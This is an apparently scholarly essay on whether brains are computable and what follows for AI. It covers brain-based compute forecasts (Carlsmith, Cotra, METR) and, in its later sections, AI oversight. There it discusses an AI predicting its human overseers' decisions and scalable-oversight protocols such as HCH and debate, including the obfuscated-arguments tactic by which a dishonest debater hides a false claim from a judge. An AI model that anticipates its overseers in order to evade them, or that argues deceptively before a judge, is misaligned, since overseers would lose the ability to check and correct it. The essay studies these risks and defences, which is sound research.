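Running the program could never confirm the hypothesis, but a finite proof can, because the undecidability of the halting problem does not prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Solving such a problem is therefore not a sign of hypercomputation in a person or a machine.

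Good's argument depends specifically on machines' ability to improve AI, and success at games or conversation is little evidence of that. To test the proportionality thesis, researchers would need to compare several generations of AI systems and measure how much each one improves the design of the next. If people were also improving the systems, researchers would have to separate out the human contribution.

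Models also have weaknesses. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, their scores are lower on tests designed to exclude material they have already seen.

### What these results settle

When a digital system has completed a task, a program for that task exists, and people have found it and paid to run it. Risk arguments based on abilities that digital systems have already shown therefore do not depend on any form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The danger from such a system would be the same even if human brains turned out to be noncomputable.

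The results do not show that brains are computable, because a person might reach a theorem through a noncomputable process even if a machine reached it by ordinary computation. They also do not show that machines can match every human ability, since one of the abilities machines still lack might depend on such a process. But a model's failure at a task is not in itself evidence that the task requires one, because the failure may have an ordinary explanation, such as too little relevant training data. Someone who thinks noncomputability will stop AI now has to identify an ability that people have and ordinary computers cannot acquire, and conversation is no longer an obvious candidate.

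If people were super-Turing, the books and papers in a model's training data might serve as advice in Wiedermann's sense, giving the model finite pieces of information that no machine could have worked out alone. Models might then stop improving once they needed insights that nobody had written down. One way to test this would be to train a system without human proofs, using only axioms and a program that checks each attempted proof. If it matched the best mathematicians, its success could not be due to noncomputable insight from their work.

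## Compute forecasts anchored to the brain

A compute anchor is an estimate of how many operations human-level AI requires, based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. Forecasters can use one to get from the claim that machines could match people to a predicted date. They project how much computing developers will be able to afford each year and find the year in which it reaches the estimate.

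The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made early forecasts of this kind by comparing computer hardware with the brain's processing speed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040, while Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. The main objection was that fast hardware is useless without the right software, which might be very hard to create. Later forecasters therefore estimated the computation needed to train an AI system as well as to run it, because training produces software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

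### Carlsmith's estimate

The brain figure behind the best-known of these later forecasts comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith assumes that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle do any cognitive task the brain can. He notes that Penrose and others dispute this assumption, but does not defend it. He specifies non-quantum computers and leaves any quantum processing in the brain out of his estimates. Because the estimates assume that ordinary computers are enough, they are not evidence against a noncomputable or quantum-computing brain.

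Like Sandberg and Bostrom's computability assumption, this assumption is much weaker than the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. It covers only tasks that can be described by their inputs and outputs, such as reading a scientific paper and writing a competent review of it.

Carlsmith measures computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Speed is in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The report uses four methods:

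- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job existing software can roughly do, then scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and a law of physics to look for a ceiling.
- The communication method compares how fast information moves around brains and computers.

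Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method and sets out the arithmetic in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires takes about the same amount, if a model uses 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith's best guess is that other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, add little to the total because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common.

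One version of the functional method starts with an image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching people at this task takes 100 times as much computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". Similar calculations from the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the retina model used.

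For the communication method, Carlsmith reports an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from the research group AI Impacts, but he did not check it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have provided 10^15 FLOP/s for $100,000. They might not have had enough memory, though, and nobody had the necessary software.

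Other estimates Carlsmith collected vary far more. Sandberg and Bostrom's range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a simple model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one of the random behaviour of single molecules. The levels of detail their workshop favoured require about 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Most of this disagreement is about how much detail a model can leave out.

### Enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith compares the project to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. If 100,000 bricks could replace the steel, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a brain-based figure is an estimate of how much computing is enough if a machine imitates the brain at some level of detail. It does not show that a machine with a different design needs that much.

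This matters most in the fine-detail case, where imitating a brain could take enormously more compute than getting the same results by another method. The two amounts would be close only if the brain's methods were close to the most efficient possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected this to be true of at least some tasks, but Carlsmith's report does not investigate the claim.

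### What Landauer's limit can bound

The limit method relies on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer formulated in 1961. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules.

A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Standard operations erase more than one bit, and Carlsmith estimates a limit of about 10^19 FLOP/s for arithmetic circuits like those in current chips.

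In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), the physicist Wolpert accepts the calculation as a rough first upper bound on bit erasures in the brain. He expects the true number to be much lower, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. This argument is a reason to doubt that matching the brain takes far more than 10^22 FLOP/s.

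However, a limit on how many bits the brain erases does not limit how many operations another machine needs to replace it, because chemistry may do in one step what a digital computer needs many steps to simulate. Carlsmith says that a reversible computer, in which each step preserves enough information to undo it, could in theory do very complicated work with very few erasures. Wolpert replies that reusing the machine requires clearing the stored information, which cancels this advantage.

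The limit on bit erasures does not bound the FLOP/s needed to match the brain if the brain does quantum computation. Apart from measurements, the steps of a quantum computation are reversible, so they need not erase any bits. A quantum computer could therefore use very little energy while passing through states too complicated for any classical computer to store. Likewise, a halting oracle that answered one question a second might have to erase only one bit a second, to clear its previous answer, but no number of FLOP/s could replace it.

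### Physical events and useful operations

In 2025, the physicist Philip Kurian published a much higher estimate of the computing capacity of living matter. He argued that earlier estimates count only electrical signals and allow a neuron about 10^3 operations a second. Citing experiments on superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together, he calculated that a network of molecules in a cell's protein filaments could reach 10^12 to 10^13. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons contained just one such network, the total would be 10^23 to 10^24 operations a second, at least a hundred million times Carlsmith's central figure.

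But the two figures measure different things. Kurian's "operations" are changes in a physical system's state, which occur in vast numbers in any object. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4E/h fully distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. If E includes all the energy equivalent to its mass, the limit for a 1.4-kilogram brain, or any other object of that mass, is about 8 × 10^50 states a second.

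An operation is useful only if the result of a task depends on it. The atoms in a computer chip vibrate roughly 10^13 times a second, but a program that imitates the chip can ignore the vibrations because they don't change the chip's output. Carlsmith likewise argues that a process inside a neuron matters only if it affects the signals the neuron sends to other cells. If flashes of light in protein filaments do affect those signals, a model must include the effect, but that might take far fewer operations than simulating every flash. Kurian's figure would be a reasonable compute anchor only if each change of state separately affected what the brain can do.

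### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain figure in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six anchors to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The research group Epoch AI summarised the report in 2022.

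| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that needs 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with 1,000 to 10^6 seconds per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with 10^6 to 10^9 seconds per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
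| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure a brain performs

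10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

while growing up. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Some increase was clearly necessary. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and did not transform the world. This does not show that Carlsmith's brain figure was too low, because PaLM may simply have learned less from each operation than a child does.

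The three horizon anchors assume that the AI performs about as many operations per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. The brain figure also determines how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the network has, and networks with more parameters need more training examples. The "horizon" is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. The training compute is the number of operations per subjective second multiplied by the number of subjective seconds in the training.

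The evolution anchor uses an estimate for the average animal instead of the human brain figure. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10^41 FLOP over a billion years works out to about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal.

Cotra projected three trends to turn these requirements into dates. Algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and rounded the median to 2050.

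The bold form could be true without supporting any of these dates. If a model of the brain needed 10^43 FLOP/s, a suitable program would still exist, but simulating 32 years of brain activity would take 10^52 FLOP, a hundred billion times the evolution anchor. The forecasts hold only if simulation takes a feasible amount of compute and people can find the right software by training on the scale the anchors suggest.

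### If the brain figure is wrong

Suppose the brain computes a million times more than Carlsmith thought, or 10^21 FLOP/s. The lifetime calculation then gives 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^24. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, an M-fold increase in the requirement causes a delay of

log M / log g years.

Training compute has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 10.8 years. Counting improvements in algorithms as well raises the growth to 10.7-fold a year and shortens the time to 5.8 years.

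Slower growth would lengthen the delay. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly. On that schedule, a millionfold increase over the level at the start of 2026 takes until the late 2040s, unless algorithms improve.

The horizon anchors are also more sensitive to the brain figure, because a network that performs more operations has more parameters and so needs more data. If the data needed grew in proportion to the parameters, a millionfold increase in the brain figure would multiply the training compute by a trillion. The delay would be about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth.

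In these forecasts, the fine-detail case would mean a delay, possibly a very long one. Going from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s would take about 50 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and growth at that rate is unlikely to last that long. The uncopyable-brain case need not cause any delay, since the anchors are about general human ability, not any particular person.

The quantum-speed-up case is different because the compute a classical computer needs grows exponentially with the size of the quantum computation. Each extra qubit can double the requirement, so a millionfold increase in compute covers only about 20 qubits. For 300 qubits, the formula gives a delay of about 160 years, but that much growth in compute is physically impossible. Erasing just one bit for each of the state's 2^300 amplitudes at room temperature would take about 6 × 10^69 joules, comparable to the energy equivalent of all the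 ordinary matter in the observable universe. No fixed multiplier works for every size of quantum computation, and past a few hundred qubits, classical hardware would never be sufficient. A forecaster would have to predict progress in quantum computers instead.

If the brain is noncomputable, there is no number to put into the formula, because the brain figure is meant to be the speed of a program that does what the brain does, and no program simulates a noncomputable process in general. The giant table of replies doesn't give a sensible figure either, because looking up an entry takes very few operations but no computer could store the table. Carlsmith's estimates exclude such tables by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant.

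### How Cotra's forecast turned out

The forecast's biggest error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress, not its assumptions about the brain. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with predicting that AI would advance mainly through more computing, but considers the 2050s date no longer plausible. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended the model in 2023, expected effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%.

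Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, and said at the time that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Over ten years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 54,000 in effective compute, which would offset almost any plausible error in Carlsmith's central figure.

The choice of anchors affected the forecast less than critics expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The brain figure could still be wrong, since many combinations of brain figure, horizon and efficiency penalty give the same total. Even an accurate date would not show that each part was right.

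The evidence for the efficiency penalty was especially weak. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that Cotra judged AI to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are little evidence of how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

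### Forecasts from measured performance

Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do instead of guessing what a brain-sized system would do. The AI Futures Project says that benchmark results are better evidence of how much computing human-level AI needs than comparisons with the brain are. Its model extrapolates the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured for coding tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In December 2025, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was around 2032.

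METR's own forecasting model has eight parameters. It treats progress as the product of human labour L, computing C and software efficiency S, and calculates the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do from

f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further increases lead to more automation. If 1/v is 2.5, which is within METR's range, going from 50% to 99% takes about a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. METR starts with computing growing 2.6-fold and software efficiency 5-fold a year. Together that is 13-fold, so the increase would take about four and a half years if the rates stayed the same. The full model lets automation speed up research and gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation.

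These equations don't include an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. METR instead assumes that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and describes its parameter values as educated guesses. People are still the standard of comparison, because a time horizon depends on how long an expert takes, but that time can be measured regardless of how the expert's brain works.

Other recent forecasts still rely partly on biological evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model use Cotra's method to set the training requirement, then add the effect of AI speeding up its own development. GATE's median is 2034. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030, partly by replacing the original requirement with an estimate based on what AI could already automate. But he kept Davidson's estimate of how much more computing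 full automation would take, which was based partly on how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

Cotra now works at METR and uses time horizons too. In March 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI revenue. Dropping the brain figure removes one source of error, but forecasters still have to guess whether trends will continue and what a score means for real work.

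A noncomputable or quantum-computing brain could still affect these forecasts if some research tasks required an ability that digital computers cannot match. METR's equation lets f, the automated share of research tasks, get arbitrarily close to 1, with human researchers doing only the remaining tasks. If f could never exceed 0.95, the same researchers could do at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times as much work, however much computing they had. Progress would look normal until AI approached that ceiling, so the rising trend so far cannot rule out such a limit.

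## Simulating human overseers

Most AI systems have overseers, people who judge, correct or can stop them. A capable system might be able to predict what its overseers will decide. Some writers on AI safety regard this as a danger, because people learn less from watching a system that knows how they will respond. Others want to use the same ability to make AI safer, by training systems to predict human judgements that would take too long to collect. Both the worry and the proposals assume that machines can predict people, but the proposals need much more accurate predictions.

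### Three ways to anticipate a decision

An AI system could predict an overseer's decision by simulating the person's brain, finding patterns in their past decisions, or working out what they have reason to do.

Simulating an overseer exactly would mean whole brain emulation of that person. It therefore requires the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis to hold, at least for that person's brain, along with a good enough scan and a fast enough computer.

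Finding patterns requires no assumption about how brains work. Suppose a manager has approved 900 of the last 1,000 routine purchases. If the decisions are independent and the manager's habits don't change, the standard error of the estimated approval rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

so the true rate is probably within two percentage points of 90%. The calculation uses only the frequencies. It would be just as good if the manager consulted a halting oracle before each decision.

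A noncomputable process also makes little difference to prediction if it rarely affects the outcome. If it settled one yes-or-no decision in 100, a predictor that got the other 99 right and guessed on that one would be right 99.5% of the time.

Incentives can be enough to predict a decision, even without a record of past decisions. For example, a company can predict that a regulator will investigate a fatal accident, because the law requires an investigation and the regulator's staff would lose their jobs if they didn't investigate. The company needs a rough idea of what the staff want and know, but no information about their neurons.

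Only exact simulation of an overseer needs the bold form of the thesis. A noncomputable brain would keep an overseer unpredictable only if the noncomputable process often affected the decisions that mattered and left no pattern for a predictor to find. Under Aaronson's proposal about uncopyable quantum states, too, only some choices would be unpredictable.

Unpredictable behaviour isn't evidence of noncomputability either. Someone who hears each prediction about them and does the opposite will make every announced prediction wrong, but a three-line program could do the same.

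### How well models predict people

The largest test of statistical prediction is Centaur, a model of human choices that Binz, Akata and colleagues first described in *Centaur* (2024) and published in *Nature* in 2025. They converted 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, and called the collection Psych-101. They then fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which means they trained it further on this specialised data (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026).

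Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data it was not trained on. Its average log-likelihood per choice was about −0.44, compared with −0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, to the option a person chose, while the specialised models assigned 57%. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single choice.

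Another approach is to imitate particular people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes language-model agents that each represent one real person. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), researchers built such agents from interviews with 1,052 people and asked the agents questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

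The 85% figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the agents got right. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the agents matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of them. The comparison is still sensible, because we can't expect a model to match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them.

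*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a newer test, compares two kinds of agents simulating people's attitudes to retirement. Some are given only a person's demographic details, while others also get some of that person's survey answers. Both are checked against what the real people said. The comparison matters because an agent could get a group's average right and still be wrong about most of its members. To anticipate one overseer, an AI system would need information about that overseer.

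Critics of Centaur mostly object to what Binz and colleagues concluded from its accuracy, which is that the model is a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur is on a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method could fit data from any kind of behaviour, including behaviour that no human produced. The lack of a mechanism is a strong objection to Centaur as psychology, but it is also the part of the result that matters for the worry about overseers, because it means that a model can predict people fairly well without simulating what goes on in their heads.

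None of these studies tested predictions of an expert's decisions about an unfamiliar AI system, which are very different from survey answers and choices in laboratory games. They show that statistical prediction works to some extent, but not that any system can reliably anticipate its overseers.

### The worry in the four cases

Each of the four cases would interfere with exact simulation of an overseer, just as it would with any whole brain emulation, but none undermines the results from Centaur or the interview-based agents. If human thought involves a noncomputable process, that process was at work in the participants when they answered the questions, so the measured accuracy already includes its effect.

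The cases might limit further improvement in prediction. More data and larger models could stop helping once the remaining errors all came from a process that no program can follow. Such a limit would be hard to recognise, because people's own inconsistency also limits how accurate a predictor can be. The worry therefore still applies in all four cases, though in the noncomputable-brain and uncopyable-brain cases some decisions might always be unpredictable.

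### Indirect normativity

The safety proposals begin from a different problem, which is that nobody knows how to write down everything people value. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes one response, which is to specify an AI's values indirectly, such as by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to turn this into a precise definition. Comments on the proposal in *Formalizing value extrapolation* bring out its main steps:

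1. Record a person's brain activity with neuroimaging.
2. Define H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the recordings.
3. Imagine H in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, where the person can think for as long as they like and create simulated colleagues to help.
4. Let the person's final output define a number, U, and give the AI the goal of making U as large as possible.

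The calculation of U may include a simulation of the AI, so the AI's choices can affect U's value. For example, the simulated person could define U so that it is high only if the AI hands control to a better-designed successor.

The AI only has to reason about what the search and simulation would probably produce, because running them would take far too much computing power. People can already do some of this reasoning. For example, it seems safe to guess that a thoughtful person would not give torture a high score.

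One commenter tested this reasoning by supposing that the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data, and that the AI had to begin by searching for the recordings that match it. U would be the same number as before. But even if brains are perfectly computable, an AI that could not break the hash could no longer learn from the formal definition alone that torture is bad. It would have to use other evidence about what its designers wanted.

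Computability matters at step 2. Every finite set of recordings has some program that reproduces it, so the search would succeed even if the person's brain were noncomputable. However, the program it found might differ from the person whenever the noncomputable process affected their thinking. U would then still be a definite number, but it would depend on the program's conclusions rather than the person's. The AI would have no reason to treat this as an error, because its goal would be U as defined.

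The general idea does not require a computable brain, because a definition can specify a number that nobody can calculate, such as "1 if this program halts and 0 if it doesn't". If the brain relied on a noncomputable process and scientists could describe it mathematically, they could include it in the definition of H as an oracle. The AI could then reason about the result as it reasons about other things it can't compute. Without such a description, the search over ordinary programs needs something like the bold form of the thesis to hold for the person whose judgement it uses.

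Most objections in the discussion concern the person rather than the physics. Someone alone with unlimited computing power might put off the task forever, become mentally ill, or gradually change their values. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises the proposal for leaving the hard part to imaginary uploads. It recommends finding the human decision procedure through neuroscience and then idealising it by its own standards. This alternative also assumes scientists can extract a usable procedure from the brain, so it still faces the question of computability. Christiano considered the formalisation the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but not an adequate solution.

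### HCH

Christiano later described another idealised judge, HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies in the same way. Each copy returns an answer to whoever consulted it, until the first person can answer the original question.

The number of people needed grows quickly with the depth of the tree. If everyone asks ten questions, a tree with three levels below the top needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. A tree with ten levels below the top needs about 11 billion, more than the world's population.

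Factored cognition and iterated distillation and amplification are two related research programmes that are meant to provide some of the benefit without the crowd. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as a method in which a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that are each short enough to manage. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers automate a baseline of human judgement and then amplify it. They train an AI to imitate a person who has help, then use copies of that AI as the helpers in the next round.

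A finite tree does not require brains to be computable. Real people could in principle fill every position, and any noncomputable abilities they had would contribute to the answer. Replacing them with programs does assume computability, because it must then be possible to find a program that answers as each person would. The programs must also be very reliable. If each of 1,111 programs had an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that none did would be 0.99^1,111, or about one in 70,000. HCH could still work if its questions overlapped enough for those higher up to notice and correct errors.

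### Debate before an algorithm

Debate replaces the tree with a single path through it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question in front of a human judge. The agents state their answers, then take turns making short statements to try to win the judge's verdict. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

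To study how much a judge could learn this way, they replaced the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. If the agents, Alice and Bob, are arguing about question q, Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob makes, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H decides in her favour. A standard theorem of complexity theory shows that formulas of this kind, with polynomially many turns, can express every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, even if it needs exponential time. Each of these problems therefore has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

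Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. There are 95 below 500, so if Alice gives that count correctly, the claim for the upper half must be 74 instead of 73. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and tests whether that one number is prime.

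Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only". The theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and it lets the theorist choose the judge's algorithm to suit the problem. PSPACE contains only computable problems, so debate judged by an ordinary algorithm cannot solve undecidable ones, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

### When the judge is an oracle

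As stated, the theorem doesn't apply to a judge with a noncomputable brain, because such a judge is not an algorithm. But the proof also works if H can consult an oracle. Alice still chooses some of the statements and Bob the others, and the formula still describes who can force a win, whatever rule determines the oracle's answers. The theorem therefore "relativises", meaning that it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. Debate before a judge who consulted a halting oracle could settle questions that no Turing machine can.

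The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved in the early 1990s, shows that a judge who can ask random questions needs only one untrusted prover to check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof translates the problem into polynomials and checks their values at random points. Applying this method to a human judge would require the judge's verdicts on inputs where a yes or no has been replaced by some other number, such as 17, and people have no such verdicts. The theorem also fails relative to some oracles, so it does not hold in general when human judgement is treated as an oracle.

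*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explicitly models human judgement as an oracle, a function that takes a question of a fixed length and returns one bit. The paper places no condition on how the function produces that bit. It also drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation that would take T steps, including her predictions of what a human judge would say wherever the computation needs a judgement. Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater wins with about T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge answers the same number of questions however large T is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for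 a computation of 2^40 (about a trillion) logical operations, the judge needs to read only 43 bits of the transcript.

People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also covers a judge who answers "yes" to each question with some fixed probability. For example, in a literature review on caffeine and learning, Alice might predict that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, real raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the fraction who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. The authors checked a version of this theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

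The theorem does not require the probabilities to be computable, but it assumes that repeated answers are independent and limits how much small changes in the probabilities may affect the final result. If changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, the number of human answers needed grows with K². That number can be large even when it is constant. With the published protocol's constants and K = 1, the judge would sample about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though a practical version might need far fewer.

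These theorems hold even if human judgement is noncomputable or would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate, because an oracle answers in one step by definition. But in the uncopyable-brain case, some judgements may depend on quantum states to which nobody can assign probabilities, as Aaronson suggested. Those judgements would have no fixed probability for Alice to predict, so the version with random answers would not cover them.

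### Stable arguments and single provers

Writing out a whole argument can take too long, so researchers want debaters to expand only the disputed parts. This creates the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test proves her wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both Alice and her opponent, Bob, know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, so Bob doesn't know which one to challenge.

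In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Bob respond with probabilities. If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice gains only by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. Obfuscation makes this difficult for Alice too. The debate then continues on a claim Alice selects, and a human judges the last round.

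Under the protocol, an honest Alice can win if the argument is stable and some AI strategy available to her would answer every subquestion correctly. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug and a quarter of those turn out to be flawed, half of all the studies still support it, so a claim about the majority is fairly stable. Even if neither condition holds, Bob has a strategy that keeps a dishonest Alice's average reward low and uses not much more computation than she does. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem's definition of stability.

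If no AI could predict certain human judgements, honest debaters might lose arguments that depended on them, but under the theorem dishonest debaters would gain no advantage from this. This failure would be fairly safe if training finds the strategy for Bob that the theorem guarantees. However, the practical margin may be very small. With a stability parameter of 4 and ten levels of argument, the honest debater's guaranteed average reward is 1/4^11, or about one four-millionth.

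A single prover can also work with an oracle if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They replace it with a proof system for these robust computations, in which the judge checks a random sample of the oracle's answers. If a false conclusion would require at least 1% of the answers to be wrong, 500 random checks would miss every error less than 1% of the time.

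This result applies to any oracle, because its condition concerns the computation. Another protocol, from Chen and colleagues, works only for oracles that a low-degree polynomial can describe. A database can be encoded to meet this requirement, but there is no particular reason to expect human judgement to meet it.

### Can a person judge every step?

All these protocols assume that an AI's reasoning ultimately rests on steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, defends this assumption with the efficient form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which it calls the extended Church-Turing thesis. It argues that "human judgement is a computation" and that whatever the AI does is one too, so a person could do anything the AI does with at most a polynomial slowdown.

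The argument does not need the part about human judgement. If the AI runs on a digital computer, its work already consists of simple operations, and a person could check any one of them with pencil and paper, even if the person's brain were noncomputable. An AI running on a quantum computer would pose a problem for the argument, because writing out its work in ordinary steps might take exponentially longer.

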